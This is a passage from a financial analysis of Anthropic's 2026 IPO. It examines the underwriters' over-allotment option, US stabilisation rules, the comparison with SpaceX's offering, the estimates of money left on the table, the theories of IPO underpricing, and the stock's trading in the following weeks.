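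In most IPOs, the banks buy the option shares at the same discount as the other shares, so they earn a fee on top of breaking even. The cover of Anthropic's preliminary prospectus used the standard wording, offering the option shares at the IPO price "less the underwriting discount", but the final terms set that discount at zero. At the $0.56 a share that the banks earned on the main sale, the discount on the option shares would have been $82.5 million.

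Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, said SpaceX had negotiated the same concession, but he doubted that most companies could demand it (Wang and Vinn, 2026, *Exclusive-Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers*).

The concession slightly changed the banks' incentives. With the usual discount, they would have preferred to use the option rather than buy shares on the market whenever the market price was above about $82.44. Without the discount, that threshold was $83, and they earned nothing by using the option.

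### What US rules allow

Buying a stock in order to hold up its price is ordinarily market manipulation under American law. The SEC's Regulation M makes an exception for the underwriters of a new issue and permits three methods, each with its own conditions:

- **Stabilizing bids.** A bank may post an offer to buy shares in order to prevent or slow a fall in the price. The bid can never be above the offer price, and other buyers bidding the same amount get to trade first. The bank must notify the market beforehand that the bid is a stabilizing one.
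- **Covering purchases.** The banks may buy shares to close the short position they created in the IPO. Regulation M sets no maximum price for these purchases, but the banks must notify the exchange before making them.
- **Penalty bids.** The lead bank may take back the selling commission from another bank in the group if that bank's customers quickly resell their shares and the group ends up buying them.

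American underwriters mostly rely on covering purchases, which affect the price in much the same way as a stabilizing bid but come with fewer conditions. The bank also does not have to tell the market that the price needs support.

A separate rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, limits the over-allotment option to 15% of the main sale. Banks may allocate more shares than the option covers, which creates a naked short position. They can close that position only by buying shares on the market, and they lose money if the stock rises, so they tend to take one when they expect a weak start.

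These rules don't require the banks to support a stock. Under the final prospectus, the underwriters could cover their position with shares from Anthropic or the market, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026). Morgan Stanley was the stabilization agent, the bank that would do any buying for the group.

### The exercise on 20 November

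Before the market opened on 20 November, the second day of trading, Anthropic announced that the offering had closed and that the underwriters had exercised the option in full. The latest closing price when the underwriters made that decision was therefore $97.17, more than $14 above what they would pay Anthropic per share.

On price alone, the underwriters had no reason to exercise the option at once, and they gave up a possible gain by doing so. The option had about four weeks left. If the stock rose in that time, they could still buy the shares at $83, and if it fell below $83, they could buy them for less on the market.

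A likely reason the banks exercised the option so early is that they needed the shares for delivery. Investors had paid for 1,127 million shares and were due to receive them on 20 November. If the banks had waited, they would have had to borrow 147 million shares, and few holders of a two-day-old stock have shares to lend. Anthropic also got another $12.2 billion immediately. SpaceX's underwriters had exercised their option just as early, by the offering's closing on the second trading day, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

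A former head of equity capital markets at Bank of America called the early exercise "somewhat opportunistic" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic kept IPO bankers off OpenAI work for six months*). Carsten Hesse, who follows index changes at the bank Berenberg, also criticised the move, saying investors were "losing an important potential source of buying support", EconoTimes reported.

Hesse's point is sound. While the banks were short, each share they bought reduced the number they owed. After Anthropic supplied the shares, the banks could still legally buy more, but they would have been adding to their own holdings of a falling stock, which banks are reluctant to do. The exception would be if they also had a naked short position, but none has been reported.

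#### Whether more support would have helped

The stock came close to needing support that same day. It fell at one point to $83.05, five cents above the offer price, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut* (2026), before recovering to about $89 by the close. There is no evidence that the banks were buying. One might expect such a low if a large buyer were trying to keep the price from falling below $83, but ordinary investors also like to place orders at a well-known price.

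The shares first fell below $83 on Tuesday 24 November, the fourth day of trading. They were down 5.4% at $82.78 early that day and later down 7% at roughly $81.40, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026). If the banks had still been short, they could have started buying that morning. Covering the whole position at $81.40 would have cost nearly $240 million less than investors had paid for the shares.

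It is hard to say how much difference that would have made. The 147 million shares equaled about 17% of the first day's trading volume, enough to slow a fall for some days but probably not to stop one that came with a broad sell-off in technology stocks. Index funds were a potentially larger source of demand, though they buy on a schedule and not in response to a fall. The index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close on 30 November, and the analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered, Dina reported. That is at least twice the size of the option.

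#### The option as a test of demand

On the morning trading began, Ehsan wrote that the option would show whether demand held above the offer price. This was reasonable, since underwriters who have to support a stock's price usually leave at least part of the option unused. The full exercise shows that the banks had no need to buy below $83 before the closing, and the stock had not traded below that price.

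The exercise brought in no new buyers. The investors who received the extra 147 million shares had agreed to pay for them on 18 November, along with everyone else in the IPO, and some may have resold them before the banks exercised the option. The banks only needed the market price to be above $83 on the morning they decided, and it was after one day's trading. They would have made the same choice even if long-term investors had thought $83 was too high or had stayed out of the market.

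SpaceX's underwriters also exercised their whole option, and the company's shares peaked at $201.80 on 16 June, the day after the offering closed. By mid-July the shares were below the $135 offer price, Wang and Vinn reported. The full exercise was a poor predictor of SpaceX's share price a month later and of Anthropic's four days later.

### The final totals

Several figures for the size of the IPO are in circulation, and all of them are correct for something:

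| Amount, before fees | What it includes | Number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | The main IPO | 980 million |
| $93.5 billion | The main IPO and the option | 1,127 million |
| $91.6 billion | Anthropic's part of the $93.5 billion | 1,103 million |
| $119.5 billion | The main IPO, the option and the private sale | 1,440 million |
| $117.6 billion | Anthropic's part of the $119.5 billion | 1,417 million |

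The difference between $93.5 billion and $91.6 billion is the co-founders' part of the sale. The option did not change that part because all the option shares came from Anthropic.

After the underwriters' discount, Anthropic received about $91.0 billion of the $91.6 billion. Including the private sale to seven technology companies, it raised roughly $117.0 billion before legal fees and other expenses. That nearly doubled the $131 billion in cash it had reported in October, although Google had already promised part of the money.

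### The comparison with SpaceX

Anthropic had to beat SpaceX's June sale, and the comparison depends a good deal on whether the totals include the underwriters' option. SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each and gave its underwriters an option on another 83.3 million, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). The main sale came to $75.0 billion, or $86.25 billion with the option.

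| | Anthropic | SpaceX | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main IPO | $81.34 billion | $75.00 billion | $6.34 billion (8.5%) |
| With the option | $93.54 billion | $86.25 billion | $7.29 billion (8.5%) |

The percentage is the same in both rows because both companies granted a 15% option and both groups of banks used all of it. CBS News and *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about* (Tully, 2026) both compared the two main sales, but either row is a fair comparison.

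The comparison is valid only if it includes the option for both companies or for neither. Anthropic's $93.5 billion with the option is 25% more than SpaceX's $75 billion without it, which makes the lead look three times as large as it was. Anthropic's $81.3 billion without the option is less than SpaceX's total with it, which makes it look as if Anthropic did not break the record. The $119.5 billion does not belong in a ranking of IPOs because it includes $26 billion of Class N shares that the public could not apply for.

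Many reports give SpaceX's larger total as $85.7 billion, the figure SpaceX gave as its gross proceeds. But 638,888,888 shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion. The difference is close to the $500 million SpaceX paid its underwriters, which the company probably subtracted. Anthropic's $93.5 billion is before fees, so $86.25 billion is the better comparison.

Anthropic's lead over SpaceX in new money raised is narrower, at about 6%, because Anthropic's founders sold some of the shares in its offering, while SpaceX received all the proceeds of its own. On any of these measures, both IPOs were far larger than the previous record, the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019.

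## Was $83 too low?

Anthropic sold shares at $83 that closed at $97.17 a day later, so the price appears to have been too low. It is harder to say by how much, because that depends on how many shares Anthropic could have sold at a higher price and what it got in return for the discount.

### Money left on the table

For the main IPO, the money left on the table was:

($97.17 − $83) × 980 million = $13.9 billion

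Ritter (2025), in *Money Left on the Table in IPOs by Firm*, defines it this way, counting the shares of every seller but leaving out the over-allotment option. Anthropic sold the option shares at $83 too, though, and the private buyers also paid $83:

| What the figure includes | Shares | Money left at $97.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Main IPO | 980 million | $13.9 billion |
| Main IPO and option | 1,127 million | $16.0 billion |
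| Main IPO, option and private sale | 1,440 million | $20.4 billion |

The last row is the "$20 billion" in the headline of Tully's IPO article, which relied on Ritter's expertise. Tully's figure for the main IPO alone was $14.3 billion, about $450 million more than the amount calculated from the share count and closing price.

The private sale's part of the $20 billion is doubtful because the seven technology companies had committed fixed sums. At a higher price, Anthropic would have raised the same amount from them by selling about 46 million fewer shares.

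The co-founders gave up about $335 million of the $16.0 billion on the shares they sold, or $48 million each. Anthropic gave up the other $15.6 billion, nearly as much as its third-quarter revenue.

### The same loss as dilution

At $97.17 a share, Anthropic could also have raised the same money by selling fewer shares. It received $91.6 billion, before fees, for 1,103 million shares, and would have needed to sell only 942 million at the higher price. The difference is 161 million shares, or 1.2% of the roughly 13.4 billion outstanding. Someone who owned 1% of the company after the IPO would have owned about 1.012% instead.

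An invented company in Ritter (2019), *Why Don’t Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table*, shows who pays for this. The company has 78 million shares and wants to raise $390 million, after which it will be worth $1,404 million. It can sell 39 million shares at $10 or 30 million at $13:

| | Sells at $10 | Sells at $13 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares after the IPO | 117 million | 108 million |
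| Market price | $12 | $13 |
| Value of the original owners' shares | $936 million | $1,014 million |
| Money left on the table | $78 million | None |

The original owners are $78 million poorer in the first case, which is the amount the new investors gained. The example also shows that each share is worth slightly more when a company issues fewer of them. With that correction, Anthropic's shares would have been worth about $98.45 each, and the company would have needed to issue 173 million fewer.

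Each owner lost little because Anthropic sold only a small part of the company. In Ritter's sample of American IPOs from 2009 to 2019, the average company left 5% of its market value on the table. Anthropic left about 1.1% in its main IPO. Some of that money also went back to existing owners, because the banks gave them priority. A venture fund that bought more stock at $83, for example, lost a little on its old shares but gained on the new ones.

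### Could Anthropic have sold every share at $97.17?

Nobody has shown that Anthropic could have sold the whole offering at the first day's closing price. That price is what the last few buyers of the day paid for a few shares, while Anthropic needed buyers for 1,127 million shares the evening before, when there was no market price to reassure them. If $90 was the highest price at which investors would have taken them all, Anthropic lost $7.9 billion by selling at $83, half the usual estimate based on the closing price.

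The closing price also depended on the shortage of shares. Some of the people buying on 19 November had asked for stock at $83 and received fewer shares than they wanted. If Anthropic had charged $97.17 and filled every order at that price, those buyers would have had no reason to buy more the next day, and the price might well have dropped.

Other errors make the estimate of the loss too low. The wider market fell that day, and employees could sell up to 315 million shares alongside the IPO investors. Both probably lowered the closing price.

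Only the order book, with investors' price limits, could show how many shares Anthropic could have sold at $90 or $97. An auction would have measured that demand directly. In a Dutch auction, which Tully mentions as a way SpaceX could have sold its shares in June, investors submit prices and quantities, and the company sells all its shares at the highest price that places them all. This may still leave a gap between the offer price and the market price. Google used a version of it in 2004, and its shares rose 18% on the first day, from $85 to $100.33, slightly more than Anthropic's did.

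### SpaceX, other large IPOs and the average

SpaceX's shares closed at $160.95 on their first day in June, according to Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*. That was 19.2% above the $135 offer price. The figures for the older IPOs in this table come from Ritter's list:

| Company | Year | Main IPO | First-day return | Money left on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
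| SpaceX | 2026 | $75.0 billion | 19.2% | $14.4 billion |
| Anthropic | 2026 | $81.3 billion | 17.1% | $13.9 billion |
| Visa | 2008 | $17.9 billion | 28.4% | $5.1 billion |
| General Motors | 2010 | $15.8 billion | 3.6% | $0.6 billion |
| Rivian | 2021 | $11.9 billion | 29.1% | $3.5 billion |
| Airbnb | 2020 | $3.5 billion | 112.8% | $3.9 billion |

The Chinese retailer Alibaba left $8.3 billion on the table in 2014, but Ritter excludes it from the list because it sold a different kind of security. Anthropic therefore ranks second to SpaceX on the standard definition, and still does when both totals include the option ($16.0 billion for Anthropic and $16.6 billion for SpaceX). Anthropic holds the record only if the private sale counts.

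The dollar amounts mostly reflect the size of the two sales. Anthropic left more money on the table than all 90 American IPOs in Ritter's 2025 data put together, but each of its investors made a fairly ordinary return. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, gives these averages:

| Group of American IPOs | Average first-day return |
|---|---|
| All, 1980–2025 | 19.0% |
| Technology companies, 1980–2025 | 31.2% |
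| Companies with annual sales of $500 million or more, 2001–2025 | 13.3% |
| Price below the published range, 1980–2025 | 3% |
| Price within the range, 1980–2025 | 12% |
| Price above the range, 1980–2025 | 50% |

A few very large first-day gains pull these averages up. The median return for all IPOs is 7.0%, so Anthropic's shares rose more than those in a typical IPO, though slightly less than the mean.

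Anthropic's shares rose 17% on the first day, so it gave investors a somewhat generous discount for a company of its size. SBS Star's *Analysis of 45 Years of U.S. Large-Cap IPOs*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report on Ritter's work, puts the average first-day gain for large companies at about 10%. The average gain is much higher, 50%, for companies that increased their price as Anthropic did, but most of those companies were tiny by comparison. Between 2009 and 2019, companies that priced above their range raised $453 million on average, less than the fee that Anthropic paid its banks.

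On 19 November the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 2.15% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 2.47%, so Anthropic's shares beat them by 19.2 and 19.5 percentage points. If the market's fall lowered Anthropic's share price by the same 2.47% as the Nasdaq 100, the shares would have closed at about $99.60 in a flat market, and the money left on the table would have been $16.3 billion. Ritter also found that the median first-day return was 7.2% when the Nasdaq had fallen over the previous three weeks and 9.2% when it had risen by more than 2.5%. That difference is too small to explain why Anthropic's return was so far below 50%.

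### Why companies sell shares too cheaply

Since 1980, American companies have sold IPO shares for about $250 billion less than the shares were worth at the end of their first day of trading, and economists disagree about why. *A Review of IPO Activity, Pricing, and Allocations* (Ritter and Welch, 2002) covers the main explanations.

#### Paying investors for what they know

Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt argued in 1989 that banks discount IPO shares to get investors to reveal what they think the shares are worth. Suppose a fund has studied Anthropic and thinks its shares are worth $100. If it tells the bank, the bank will raise the price, so the fund would do better to hide its interest and buy at a lower price. To get an honest answer, the bank has to give more shares to funds that reveal strong demand, while those that hide it risk getting none. It also has to raise the price by less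 than the funds' information justifies, so that they still profit from revealing it.

If this is right, the offer price should move only part of the way towards the market price. In 1993 Kathleen Hanley found this pattern in American IPOs and called it partial adjustment. It explains why the largest first-day gains come after a company has raised its price.

Anthropic's price followed the pattern. The banks raised it by $9, from the $74 midpoint of the range to the $83 offer price, and it rose another $14.17 by the first close, so the banks' increase was 39% of the total. The discount could even have saved Anthropic money. If investors had kept quiet about their demand and Anthropic had sold its 1,127 million shares at $74, it would have left $26.1 billion on the table instead of $16.0 billion.

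That comparison assumes the range was an honest estimate. Several investors thought Anthropic had set it low on purpose. If they were right, the banks already knew some of what they seemed to learn from the order book. The theory also doesn't easily explain why individuals could receive as much as a fifth of the stock, since a person who asks for ten shares at any price tells the bank very little about what the company is worth.

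#### Compensating uninformed buyers

Kevin Rock's 1986 explanation for underpricing assumes that some investors know less than others. As *Why would an issuer underprice its shares in an IPO?* summarizes it, informed investors avoid overpriced IPOs, so everyone else gets most of the shares in bad deals and few in good ones.

Suppose two companies each sell shares at $10. One is worth $12 a share and the other $9. An uninformed investor orders 100 shares of each. The good IPO is so popular that the investor gets only 20 shares and makes $40. The bad one has shares to spare, so the investor gets all 100 and loses $100. The two IPOs rose 5% on average, but this investor lost $60 and will stop buying IPOs. The investor breaks even only if both companies cut their price to $9.50.

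In Rock's account, a company discounts its shares because it needs uninformed investors' money to sell them all. Anthropic does not seem to have needed that money. Institutions alone ordered about $400 billion of stock, and even if they ordered three times what they wanted, they wanted more than the whole sale. Individuals also had about the same chance of getting shares as institutions did, whereas in Rock's account informed investors crowd the uninformed out of good deals.

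The theory concerns what investors earn across many IPOs, so a single IPO cannot refute it. An individual who got 16% of the Anthropic shares they ordered, and who will get all the shares they order in some future IPO that does badly, is in the position Rock described.

#### Favoring clients

The other explanations reflect worse on the banks. Funds can overpay a bank for ordinary trading in the hope of getting more shares in popular IPOs, which lets the bank earn money from a low offer price.

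Ritter gives an example in which funds pay banks 30 cents in extra commissions for every dollar of first-day profit. A bank with a 7% fee that raises the offer price by $1 gains 7 cents a share in fees but loses 30 cents in commissions. Anthropic's banks had even less reason to push for a high price, because their fee was evidently fixed at $550 million. At 30 cents on the dollar, the $16.0 billion first-day profit would have been worth $4.8 billion to them, nearly nine times the fee.

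The 30 cents is an assumption, and it can't apply to the individuals who bought through a brokerage app. There is no evidence that any fund paid Anthropic's banks in this way. Tully still expects the underwriters to collect large commissions from the clients who received shares.

Anthropic also had unusually strong bargaining power with its banks. It negotiated their fee down to less than 1% of the sale and paid them nothing for the option shares, so it could presumably have negotiated hard on the offer price too. But banks that accept a very low fee may expect to make their money elsewhere.

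Ritter (2011), in *Equilibrium in the IPO Market*, argues that theories based on information cannot explain why IPO discounts are so large. He attributes their size to banks that want to underprice, too little competition among those banks, and companies that care more about a bank's other services than about maximizing proceeds. Few banks can run an $80 billion sale, and Goldman Sachs led both Anthropic's and SpaceX's offerings.

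#### Why the owners put up with it

Companies rarely complain about a low offer price. Tim Loughran and Ritter suggested in 2002 that this is because owners focus on how much richer they have become and see the loss as a small deduction from a much larger gain.

Ritter's example is Ceridian, a payroll-software company that went public in April 2018. Its largest owner, the investment firm Thomas H. Lee Partners, expected its stake to be worth about $1.34 billion, but two weeks later it was worth $2.09 billion. The low offer price cost the firm $120 million, but Ceridian hired two of the same banks to lead its next share sale that November.

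Anthropic's founders were in a similar position. Each kept about 239 million shares, worth $17.7 billion at the midpoint of the range and $23.2 billion at the first close. The discount cost each of them roughly $330 million, including the shares they sold and their part of Anthropic's loss but not the private sale. That is 6% of the $5.5 billion gain on each founder's remaining shares.

This explanation holds only if the founders compared the result with the published range. Over the summer, people talked about a $2 trillion valuation, or about $110 a share on the fully diluted count. Anyone who still had that figure in mind would have found $97 disappointing and seen no windfall to soften the loss.

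Loughran and Ritter (2004) examined why companies tolerated larger losses from low offer prices in some periods than in others. First-day returns averaged 65% in 1999 and 2000. One hypothesis they discuss is that managers accepted low prices because their incentives had changed, for instance because they owned less of their companies and so had less to lose. That does not describe Anthropic, whose seven founders kept about an eighth of the outstanding shares. The company also did not set aside cheap stock for the managers' friends and family, another common reason for executives to like a low price.

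#### What would tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be a list of every investor's order, with its price limit and date, and the number of shares the investor received. If Benveniste and Spindt are right, the funds that gave the banks early and specific information got the best allocations. If the banks were favoring clients, the best allocations went to the funds that paid them the most, and those funds' commissions probably rose in the weeks around 18 November. The banks have the order and commission records but do not publish them.

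The public information about who received shares fits either account. The banks gave no shares to more than half of the institutions that applied, and they favored existing backers and American funds. Existing backers may know the company best, but they may also be the banks' best customers.

Testing Rock's theory requires data on many IPOs, including failures, to see whether individuals get more of the bad ones. Anthropic's choice of banks when it next sells stock will give a small clue to the founders' attitude.

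### The case that $83 was high enough

Some investors thought $83 was too high. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the British wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, called the valuation "too rich for our tastes" on the day of pricing (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). He cited many unknowns, including the size of the market and how well Anthropic could defend its position. The billionaire fund manager Ken Fisher told the same magazine that investors should think twice about buying in the IPO or soon after, because better opportunities often come much later.

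These objections concern whether to buy the stock, not whether Anthropic could have charged more for it. A seller gets what buyers will pay on the evening the price is set, even if they are wrong about the value. So $83 may have been less than investors would have paid and also more than the shares will turn out to be worth. New Constructs, which valued Anthropic at $144 billion, would have to agree that the founders should have sold at the highest price they could get.

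The record of large IPOs gives the skeptics some support. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that 11 of the 15 biggest US IPOs since 2006 were below their offer price a year later. Terrats, whose own company builds products on Claude, still thinks it short-sighted to judge Anthropic by that figure. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year on Anthropic's models rose from about 950 to over 11,900 in twelve months. He concedes that two customers provide nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract.

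Phillips compared six big technology IPOs, from Facebook's in 2012 to the chip designer Arm's, measuring from the first day's close instead of the offer price. Six months later, five of the six had fallen. An investor who put $10,000 into each would have had $53,654, compared with $64,110 from the S&P 500. Most of that shortfall came from the electric-car maker Rivian, where the $10,000 shrank to $2,262. The other five investments together gained almost 3%.

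SpaceX's shares also fell, to $108.27 by 5 August, 20% below the offer price. They had recovered to about $138 when Anthropic began trading. Measured at that price, SpaceX gave up very little money by selling at its offer price.

### The share price after the first day

Anthropic's own shares went below $83 within a week and then rose well above their first-day price. This table measures the money left on the table at each close, including the option shares:

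| Date (2026) | Closing price | Compared with $83 | Money left on 1,127 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% | $16.0 billion |
| 20 November | About $88.90 | +7% | $6.7 billion |
| 23 November | About $87.60 | +6% | $5.2 billion |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −1.3% | −$1.2 billion |
| 27 November | About $91.85 | +11% | $10.0 billion |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +28.3% | $26.4 billion |
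| 2 or 3 December | $119.68 | +44.2% | $41.3 billion |

The approximate prices follow from the percentage changes that news reports gave for those days or the next session.

The stock was below $83 before the market opened on Tuesday 24 November (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). It fell as low as $75.61 that day before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026).

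Nobody had a good explanation for the shares' fall below $83. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found the cause unclear and quoted the technology analyst Dan Ives, who thought investors were putting their money into other companies. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) noted that Anthropic's stock had missed a rally in AI stocks on the Monday, so a general fall in technology stocks does not account for all of the drop. An analyst quoted by Dina called the fall "the real price discovery", while the brokerages Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive about the stock.

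The week's low was $73.85, most likely on Wednesday 25 November. The shares then rose by more than 10% on Friday and by 15.9% on Monday 30 November, to $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its main indexes that Monday, so funds that track them had to buy the stock at any price.

The shares kept rising. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that they closed at $119.68 on Thursday 3 December, but the article was published before trading ended that day, so the price may be Wednesday's. Terrats reported that the shares had traded as high as $123.20 by Friday.

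The offer price looks slightly too high against the share price on 24 November and $41 billion too low against the price nine days later. Neither comparison is much help in judging the decision on 18 November, because the later prices reflect news and purchases that the banks could not have known about. The price swings do show how rough any estimate had to be. On 30 November alone the stock rose $14.60, more than the $14.17 gap between the offer price and the first close.

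The closes from 20 to 24 November are probably the best guide to what Anthropic could have charged. By then the most eager buyers had their shares, and index funds had yet to do most of their buying. Investors were paying between $82 and $89. They were nervous that week, which may have made the stock too cheap, but they had also been nervous when Anthropic set its price. A price a few dollars higher would probably have worked, but at $97 investors would have been losing money by the second day.

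Trading in roughly a tenth of the company produced all these prices, and more shares come out of the lock-up from 15 December.
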